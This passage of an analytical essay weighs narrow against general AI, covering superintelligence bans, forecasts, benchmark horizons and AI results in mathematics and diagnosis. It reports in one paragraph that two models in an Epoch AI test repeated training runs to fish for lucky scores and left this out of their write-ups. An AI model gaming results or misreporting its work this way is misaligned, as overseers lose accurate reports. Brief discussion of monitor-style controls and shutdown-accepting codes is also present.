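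With costs like these, automation may spread quickly across tasks, because a model good enough for a few valuable jobs may need only a little more work to do many others. Only a few companies can afford to train the best models, and services that look independent may all be built on the same model and share its faults. That would weaken Drexler's safeguards. If the transport designer and its critic share a blind spot about flooding, the critic won't catch the mistake. But a government can monitor a handful of companies more easily than it can monitor thousands.

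In 2023, Drexler granted that language models put broad abilities into a single system, which significantly weakened, but did not settle, his earlier argument that a general agent would be needlessly complicated. He also granted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. But he maintained that his abstract model fitted events quite well, because one general technology was supplying distinct services such as translation, summarising and writing code, and its generality made specialising easier. He knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful single agent would be more valuable than an organisation of AI systems with assigned roles. Developers could still use training and instructions to make copies of a model differ, and could choose whether to let them communicate or remember anything.

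His reply preserves the idea of task-focused services, but it gives up much of their independence from one another. Different instructions can make one copy of a model a designer and another a critic, but they can't guarantee that the critic knows something the designer doesn't. The return of agents is clearer evidence against his view, since he said in 2019 that there was little practical reason to build general agents, and companies now run them.

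### Narrow by default in public services

Relins and Birks (2026), two researchers at the University of Leeds, want police forces and other public services to choose a narrow tool wherever one would do the job and they have the data and expertise to build it. They say in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that an agency that picks a general-purpose foundation model instead should record why it had to.

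Their main reason is that people can measure a narrow tool's mistakes. A program that compares two photographs of faces is either right or wrong about whether they show the same person, so its developers can count the errors and check whether it makes more of them with one ethnic group than another. Errors in a summary of a witness statement are harder to count, because every sentence may be true and the summary may still mislead by leaving something out. Its wording may also be biased, for instance if the model tends to call people from one group "aggressive" and people from another "distressed".

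General models also make mistakes harder to notice. A language model will readily give reasons for its conclusion, but researchers have found that those reasons often aren't what produced the conclusion. Relins and Birks cite a study of 19 models and nearly 77,000 participants in which the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A police supervisor who wants to check a summary properly has to read the original statements, which takes the time the software was supposed to save. With a narrow tool, the supervisor adds context to a score whose error rate is known, rather than redoing the machine's work.

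Proponents of narrow tools think even the difficulty of building them is useful. Developers have to define success, inspect their data and hire specialists, so few tools reach the public and regulators have some chance of keeping up. With a general model, a new use requires only a prompt.

The rule applies to the model, regardless of the product built on it. A program that only summarises witness statements counts as general-purpose if it runs on a general-purpose model, and so does a longer process that uses such a model for only one step. By this standard, much of what Drexler called specialised services in 2023 wouldn't be narrow.

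Relins and Birks also want police to stop using general-purpose models in operations until researchers know how to test them for specific police tasks. They probably go too far in calling human review of such work incoherent. A force could ask officers to summarise one statement in fifty themselves and compare their summaries with the model's. Officers would sometimes disagree about which summary was better, but the force would learn roughly how often the model left out something important. This would take about 2% of the effort of summarising every statement by hand.

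Some proponents of narrow tools concede that narrow AI has a poor record in criminal justice, and that there will often be no narrow alternative. Their preference limits only the range of tasks a system can do, so it would allow a welfare program that stops payments before an official looks at the case.

### Keeping the knowledge and removing the agent

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues described a design called Scientist AI, which would have broad capabilities but would not act in pursuit of goals. One part produces theories that could explain the available data and estimates how likely each is. Another part answers questions by taking all those theories into account. If asked whether a new drug is safe, it might say there is an 80% chance, whereas a system trained to please people might simply say yes. It might be unsure because two theories of how the drug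 works fit the trial results but make different predictions about the liver.

Bengio's team wants to avoid training Scientist AI to imitate people or win their approval, because they fear that such training can give it goals of its own, including self-preservation. They suggest using it to speed up research and to supervise other AI systems. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if that chance exceeded a limit set by people. This would still give the machine a small amount of authority, since its estimate would stop an action without human review. Scientist AI is also much less useful than an agent, because it cannot run a drug trial or book a laboratory.

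In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, would still allow some agents and some general systems. Examples are a driverless car, which acts by itself but can do little except drive, and a chatbot that covers many subjects but only answers questions. He would stop developers from combining all three properties, partly through legal limits on the computing power behind a single system. People would keep their authority because no permitted system could take over their whole role.

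Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the institute, makes a similar case for tools. He argues that AI its makers can control could provide the cures and cheap energy people hope for, and that AI companies should have to demonstrate safety before they sell a product, as drug companies do. Both proposals rule out machines that could replace a worker entirely, and many companies would see that as giving up their main goal.

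### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft has publicly adopted part of this programme. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, set out his position in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), an essay that Business & Finance carried. He writes that what kind of AI the world really wants is probably the most important question of our time, and he answers that AI must stay subordinate to humanity. He wants to avoid "an unbounded entity with total autonomy" and concentrate on "domain-specific superintelligence".

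Bostrom's definition of superintelligence rules out a domain-specific one, so by that definition Suleyman is describing very good narrow AI. Suleyman's plan limits breadth to a domain, agency to something less than total autonomy, and authority to whatever people allow. The limit on agency is the vaguest, because a system could plan and act for weeks without being totally autonomous. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman told him that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

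In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the company ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Its models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get round a rule. These corrigibility requirements restrict agency and authority but would apply equally to a general-purpose model, so the code doesn't carry out Suleyman's promise to specialise. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027, so it is too early to know whether models trained on the code would behave as it requires.

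### The Statement on Superintelligence

A company that holds back on its own may lose customers to one that doesn't. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would apply to everyone and last until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project.

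The Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Meghan, the Duchess of Sussex, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon among its supporters. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, also lists Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories, then just over 50,000, as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. By June 2026 the institute had counted 134,015 signatures. That is still a tiny share of the public, and the signatories' political range is more impressive than their number.

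Critics object that nobody knows exactly where advanced AI ends and superintelligence begins, which would make a ban hard to enforce. They also warn that it could delay useful science and drive research underground. Supporters often point to nuclear non-proliferation as a model, but inspectors can look for uranium, while a dangerous model is a file that somebody can copy. (The computing centres that train such models are easier to find.)

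The conditions for lifting the ban would also be hard to apply. The Statement names no body to judge whether scientists agree or how much public support is enough. Scientists may also struggle to agree that a superintelligence would be safe before anyone has built one, though they could learn something from weaker systems. People who think a mistake would be irreversible will consider a ban that is too hard to lift safer than one that is too easy to lift.

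The Statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This definition depends on breadth and ability, not on whether the system acts as an agent. A protein predictor would therefore remain legal however good it became, but a version of Karnofsky's tool or Bengio's Scientist AI that surpassed people at everything would be banned until both conditions were met, even if it only answered questions.

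The congressional bill to ban superintelligence sets a lower threshold. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announced it on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Under Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system is superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", if somebody could easily modify it to do so, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Today's language models already match people at many kinds of task, so a court that read "broad range" generously could apply the ban to products now on sale, including the model that compares draft budgets for a finance minister.

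## Whether one system can become superhuman at everything

A ban on superintelligence matters only if someone could build it. Many researchers doubt this, but in different ways. Some argue that no single system of any design could ever beat people at everything, which would permanently rule out a superintelligent decider. Others expect it to take decades, or think that today's language models are the wrong way to build it. Those views still allow that a later or different kind of machine could succeed.

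### Whether people are general

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) criticize the idea of general intelligence itself. They focus on "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for a machine that can do roughly whatever people can. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is a co-author.

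They argue that people are not general either. Evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and those tasks feel easy even when they are not. Walking across a crowded room is hard for a robot, while chess, which people find hard, is easy for a computer. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is good only by human standards, because a programmer can now write a much stronger chess program without great difficulty. People also cannot hunt moths in the dark by listening for echoes, as bats do.

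All this seems right, but it makes superintelligence easier to reach. If human ability is a bundle of special skills with large gaps between them, a machine only has to outperform humans at those skills to meet Bostrom's definition, not be good at every task anyone could describe.

### No free lunch

Their mathematical argument uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for optimisation in 1997. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for learning from examples. If every possible problem is equally likely, then on average all learning methods do equally well on cases they have not seen.

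Suppose a shop is either open or shut on each of three days, and all eight possible patterns are equally likely. A learner sees that the shop is open on Monday and Tuesday and has to predict Wednesday. Two patterns fit what it has seen, one with the shop open on Wednesday and one with it shut. The learner will therefore be right half the time, whether it predicts that the shop will stay open, predicts that it will shut, or tosses a coin. The same is true for anything else it might have seen on the first two days, so every learner averages 50%.

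Real shops keep regular hours, though. If nine in ten shops that open on Monday and Tuesday also open on Wednesday, a learner that expects the pattern to continue is right 90% of the time, and one that expects it to break is right 10% of the time. The theorem still holds, because it gives worlds where the past is no guide to the future as much weight as worlds like ours, where it is.

The theorem also applies to people. A Nobel laureate does no better on average than random guessing across every conceivable problem. So the theorem doesn't rule out a machine outperforming the laureate on the problems people actually face.

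Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each one shrinks to nothing. This is a good objection to a machine that can do anything computable, but people care about a finite number of tasks, and the same learning often serves several of them. For example, a system that has learned to read for legal work doesn't need to learn to read again for medicine.

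### Hassabis's reply

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already answered LeCun in December 2025. He said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had defined in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals in all computable environments. Hassabis made the weaker claim that the brain, like an idealised computer, could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. In that sense, he said, brains are "extremely general".

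Goldfeder and colleagues reply that human intelligence is not general. They doubt that the brain matches an idealised computer even in principle. If it does, people still have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People think their intelligence is general because they can't see their own blind spots.

The fraction is tiny. For example, a hospital might use a rule that decides from ten yes-or-no facts about a patient whether to admit them or send them home. Ten facts can combine in 2^10 = 1,024 ways, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits. But nearly all of these rules are patternless lists of 1,024 answers that no hospital would want to use. Neither side's argument settles whether one machine could beat people at the things people care about, because Hassabis relies on resources that no brain has and his critics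 count problems that nobody needs to solve.

Goldfeder and colleagues seem to think something like this is possible. They want researchers to aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would judge it by how fast it learns. If it learned fast enough, it would be hard to tell apart from Bostrom's superintelligence. But they reject the idea that one fixed model will be best at everything at once, and they would rather combine strong specialists, much as Drexler would.

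### Proteins and laundry

Their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. One reason is "negative transfer", where training a model on one task makes it worse at another. For example, suppose a model has a single adjustable number, and one task needs it to be 1 while the other needs it to be 3. Training on both tasks gives a compromise of 2, which is off by 1 for each. With two adjustable numbers and an input identifying the task, the model could get both right, but it would be twice the size.

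Breadth therefore has drawbacks, but its benefits may outweigh them. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning one task can help a system learn others with a common structure. Foundation models also save money when a company wants many services.

In many large models, a small component called the router sends each piece of text to a few of the model's many sub-networks, and the rest stay idle. Goldfeder and colleagues regard this as specialisation inside an apparently general system, but the sub-networks may not be specialists in any ordinary sense. When Albert Jiang and colleagues at the French company Mistral examined their model Mixtral in 2024, they found no obvious pattern linking sub-networks to topics.

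Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a broad system could match a protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization". They thereby concede most of the case for general systems, because a user would still have one system that could do many things, even if its sub-networks were specialists.

One argument about planning is that the general problem is intractable. If a planner can choose among 10 actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 possible plans. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years. Computer scientists have strong reasons to think that no method will be fast in the worst case.

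Most useful problems are easier than the worst case. A van with 30 deliveries has about 2.7 × 10^32 possible routes, but software finds a good one within seconds, partly because neighbouring addresses usually belong together on the route. A specialised planner has shortcuts like this built in, while a general one would have to recognise the kind of problem and choose suitable shortcuts, which is harder but not obviously impossible. The result still means that a superintelligent ruler, like a human one, couldn't promise the best possible plan in every situation.

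A specialist such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, might remain better at its task than every general system. A general system could still be superintelligent, because Bostrom's definition compares it with people, not with other machines. For example, it could lose every chess game to the best engine and still beat Magnus Carlsen.

### Errors that pile up

LeCun has another argument, aimed at language models in particular. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose every step has a probability *e* of going fatally wrong. In a 2024 lecture that Goldfeder and colleagues cite, LeCun gave the probability that an answer of *n* steps is correct as:

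P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

If *e* is 0.01 and there are 100 steps, the probability is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 1,000 steps it is roughly 1 in 23,000.

The formula assumes that the risk is the same at each step, that the mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one. The last assumption is the weakest, because an agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and try again. If it corrects nine mistakes in ten, the effective error rate drops to 0.001, and its chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%.

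Even with no repairs, the formula allows for rapid progress, because halving the error rate *e* doubles the length of task that a model can complete with 50% success. That length is about 0.69 divided by *e*, which gives 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and about 690 at 0.1%.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks something close to this length. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", which is the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable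 answers. If only the rate of uncorrected errors had changed, it would have fallen to about a 27th of its earlier level in 20 months. Models probably made fewer mistakes and corrected more of them.

Success half the time is still a low standard. If mistakes are equally likely at every point in a task, a model that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under 9 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes. A programmer can throw away failed attempts, but a government that decides wrongly about going to war usually can't undo the mistake.

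The horizons are also rough estimates. For an earlier version of the test, METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low. November's figure of 27 hours was close to her original guess, though METR had made the tasks harder in the meantime.

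A model with twice the time horizon is also not necessarily twice as capable. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same increase in temperature.

A more serious worry is that test tasks may be tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's tests with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Impossible requests could explain part of this gap. If they make up more than a fifth of what employees ask for, no model can reach 80%. But explaining the whole gap would take a lot of impossible requests, and messy instructions and missing context are a normal part of work.

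### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually and under human control. They are less concerned with what a machine could do in a test.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate *invention*, such as a new kind of language model, from *innovation*, which turns it into products, and *adoption*, when people decide to use them. Each takes time. A hospital that wants to use an excellent diagnostic model still has to buy it, connect it to its records, train its doctors and find out who is liable for mistakes. They therefore expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. This argument is about AI's effects, so it would remain sound even if somebody built a superintelligence next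 year. It applies less well to a government that has already decided to hand over power, because a single law can change who makes a decision much faster than a whole economy can reorganise its work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are much more powerful than people 5,000 years ago because they have better technology, not better brains. Similarly, a brilliant AI with no money, machinery or legal authority can't do much on its own. This is a good reply to the claim that a clever enough machine would automatically rule the world. But people could still give the machine power, as Goertzel and Sætra propose in different ways.

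They also think that some tasks, such as election forecasting, have a ceiling not far above what skilled people already achieve. Suppose that, on all the evidence anyone could collect, a party has a 70% chance of winning. A common way to score forecasts is to square the error, so lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster would say 70% and get an average score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A person who said 65% would average 0.2125, so even a superintelligence could improve on that by only 0.0025.

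It is hard to know where the ceiling is. A machine might notice evidence that people had missed and correctly raise its estimate of the party's chances to 95%, and then the best possible score would be less than 0.05. Without chess computers, Carlsen's skill might also have looked close to the limit of chess. So AI may well catch up with the best people at a task like this and then improve little, but nobody can assume so in advance.

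Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", but they don't say it is impossible. They expect AI to become far more advanced than it was in 2025 and admit that they don't know what will come after that. They describe their forecast as a median outcome and give no probabilities. In November 2025 they published a joint article with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who had written *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress. Both sides agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed a strong form of AGI in the near future, so their main disagreement is about how likely that is.

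### The missing innovations

Cal Newport, also a computer scientist, writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody has any idea how to build superintelligences, and that "we don't even know if they're possible". He thinks that if they are possible, they are "many, many key technical innovations away", and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough.

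His title goes further than this, since not knowing whether something is possible is different from knowing that it isn't. He is more definite that the current method won't work, but his essay does little to defend that claim. He does make the useful point that AI includes more than language models. The programs that steer driverless cars and beat people at board games mostly work in other ways, so superintelligence might still be possible even if language models reach a dead end. LeCun, for example, thinks language models have serious flaws but wants to build better systems that learn to predict how the world will respond to their actions.

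AI companies reply that their models will help find the missing innovations. Newport dismisses this as a story futurists have told since the 1960s, but researchers can now test the claim.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave each of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked it to invent a better way of training a language model. It then compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that paper or had access to the internet.

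On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. Accounting for its method's slower training reduced that to 15%, much of which seemed to come from ideas it had already learned. Fable's technique didn't help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance. Fable wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

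Two newer models fell short of the human paper even though they had probably seen it during training. This suggests that models have trouble both thinking of research ideas and carrying them out. But the test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye say progress has been "exceptionally fast".

Evidence from inside Anthropic is more favourable to the companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment by METR, which concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had up to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*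 (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

These results are compatible because a model can speed up research without having the important ideas. It can write code and run experiments while people decide what to try. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

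Full automation of research might not lead straight to superintelligence either. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI does more research work, total research effort increases, and the extra effort produces better AI. The middle step could fail if experiments need more computing power than is available. Suppose experiments held back by limited computing power take a quarter of each project's time. If AI made the rest of the work instantaneous, research would go four times as fast, and adding more AI researchers would not speed it up further. Davidson says the evidence from Anthropic rules out the strictest version of this limit, since research has already doubled in speed, but a limit could still appear later. He now expects automated AI research much sooner than before, but is only moderately more confident that it would set off an explosion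 in AI progress.

### Uneven abilities

To become superhuman at everything, a system would have to improve at more than programming. Epoch AI has found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This is because developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when developers can tell quickly and easily which attempts succeeded.

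METR's November tests also included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models struggled with open-ended work. But the best models' test designs improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in about a year.

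Even within AI research, a model's abilities vary a lot. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's experience, its own agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They failed 75% of the time on complex programming for the software that runs the company's models.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own employees' work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, an average of 65% against the standard Epoch expects of its staff. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) scored Fable 5.2 at 82% and GPT-6.2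 Astra at 65%.

None of the six models in the November test fully met the staff standard on any task. On research tasks they tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is particularly worrying in a system that might have to judge its own policies. The two top models were about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results but differed by 17 points at real work, so a benchmark score may be a poor guide to how well either model does real work.

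General-purpose systems are nonetheless approaching expert level at a wide range of tasks. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) counts an AI as AGI if it can match most human experts at the majority of mental tasks people do on a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 nearly meets this definition, with important gaps. The definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. But a system that nearly meets it can do many kinds of work, which is hard to reconcile with the view that broad competence is a myth.

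### Forecasts

Informed people still disagree widely about timing, as three forecasts from November 2026 show. Legg, who helped found DeepMind, gave his in a post that Digg reported. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published his in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he had expected superintelligence to take much longer. The researcher Ege Erdil gave his forecast in a debate that Patel hosted.

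| Forecaster | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | More than 50% likely before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Patel | AI that matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | A rapid acceleration that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% likely before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation of work | 2040, as a median |

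The forecasts are closer together than the dates suggest, because they describe different events. Legg defines "minimal AGI" as a machine that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, so it could arrive in 2027 and still be much worse than the best experts. Patel's 2030 forecast is much more demanding, but an AI that matched the best experts would still not meet Bostrom's definition, which requires greatly exceeding them. Erdil's median is the latest date in the table, but he also thinks AI has about a one in five chance of surpassing every human expert in just over two years.

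## Whether the tasks people want done need general capability

Advocates of superintelligence hope for new medicines, better forecasts, scientific discoveries and a stable climate. If specialised systems can provide these, there is much less reason to take the risks of building one system that does everything. Specialised systems lead in some fields, but general models have overtaken them in others. Some of the best systems are general models that engineers have set up for a single job.

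### Proteins and weather

AlphaFold is the best evidence for specialist AI. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a contest to predict shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and the organisers regarded 90 as roughly as good as a laboratory result.

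The program first looks up similar proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. A neural network trained on about 170,000 known structures uses these clues to place the atoms and estimate how reliable each part of the prediction is. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

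Goldfeder and colleagues credit this success to designing and training the program for one scientific task. They accept the "bitter lesson" that methods that exploit more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. Engineers may therefore need to know less and less about proteins to build such a program. But Goldfeder and colleagues expect the program itself to keep benefiting from specializing in proteins.

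Narrow AI also works well for weather forecasting. Forecasters traditionally simulate the physics of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, instead learned from about 40 years of past weather. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip, and it beat the leading conventional forecast, from the European weather centre, on about 90% of 1,380 measures. In 2025 the centre began running its own AI model, which it says uses about a thousandth of the energy of its conventional model.

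Language models learn mostly from text, so they are unlikely to match programs like AlphaFold unaided. But they hardly need to, because a general model can run AlphaFold as a biologist does and then explain the result.

Proteins and weather also suit specialized AI unusually well. Unlike most public problems, both fields have a huge stock of careful measurements and a clear test of success, and they follow laws of physics that don't change in response to a forecast.

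### Mathematics

Specialized AI systems led in mathematics until recently. In 2024 two DeepMind systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. This was a silver-medal score, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later a version of Google's general model, Gemini, achieved a gold-medal score of 35, working from the problems in English and within the contest's time limit. The problems were different, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the general system needed less human help.

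General models have since been used for research. In December, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. AI systems and mathematicians had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes the same analysis as finding that people working without AI resolved seven of the 95 top-300 problems resolved in 2026.

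The largest single batch of results came from OpenAI on 6 October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes it to an "internal frontier model" and reports that the average computing used was equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. So a general model produced the batch with very little specialised tooling.

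In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 problems in the release, 63% of them fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases. They very roughly estimated the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. However, OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, so only one in eleven led to a published result. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost roughly $1,100 to $11,000, which is still cheap by the standards of a research grant.

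The most famous result took more human effort. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spaced. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays *Quanta Magazine*'s account that Alpöge repeatedly guided Claude over months of work. The argument ran to more than 250,000 pages in prose, so Alpöge published it only as computer code.

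Mathematicians could accept the proof within days because of Lean, a narrow tool that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean can't suggest a theorem or tell an important one from a dull one. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes running all 175,187 files through Lean and then using a second, independently written checker. Neither found an error, and the proof used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

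People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. That was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because a widely used Lean library already included it. It is harder for hundreds of less familiar problems. When Leech and colleagues wrote, 42% of OpenAI's results had complete Lean certificates, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had also withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

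So a simple program can catch the mistakes of a far more capable system, and mathematicians don't have to trust Claude to trust its proof. This works well, but it depends on mathematics having agreed rules for what counts as a proof. Nobody could write a similar program to certify that a climate treaty is fair, because there are no agreed rules for fairness.

Breadth within mathematics probably helped with the Riemann hypothesis. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which is more than almost any mathematician knows well. Training on other subjects, such as law and cookery, may have helped Claude follow instructions or write code, but once a company has trained such a model, it could restrict its use to mathematics. Specialised work may therefore need general training without needing a system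 that does every job.

### Diagnosis

Medicine shows what engineers can add to a general model. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

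In June 2025, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft described an earlier version, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of possible illnesses, the second chooses tests, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. The panel then decides whether to ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A separate model holds the patient's file and reveals only what the panel asks for.

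That study also tested OpenAI's o3, the model underneath, without the panel:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, without reference materials | 20% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 79% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the panel | 80% | $2,396 |
| o3 with the panel, set for accuracy | 86% | $7,184 |

The general model supplied nearly all the accuracy. The panel mainly cut costs, by about 70% without losing accuracy. For slightly less than the cost of o3 alone, it could also get seven more cases in a hundred right.

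These are good results on a somewhat artificial test. A simulated patient doesn't forget symptoms or lie about drinking. Every case from the journal has a definite, usually rare diagnosis, whereas many people who visit a doctor have nothing seriously wrong. The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary practice, and on those the system led physicians by 33 points rather than 47.

MAI-DxO is a specialist tool to the hospital that uses it, but Relins and Birks would call it general-purpose because it runs on a general model. Their label is more informative about its accuracy, because a hospital that refused general models would lose most of that accuracy.

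### Software

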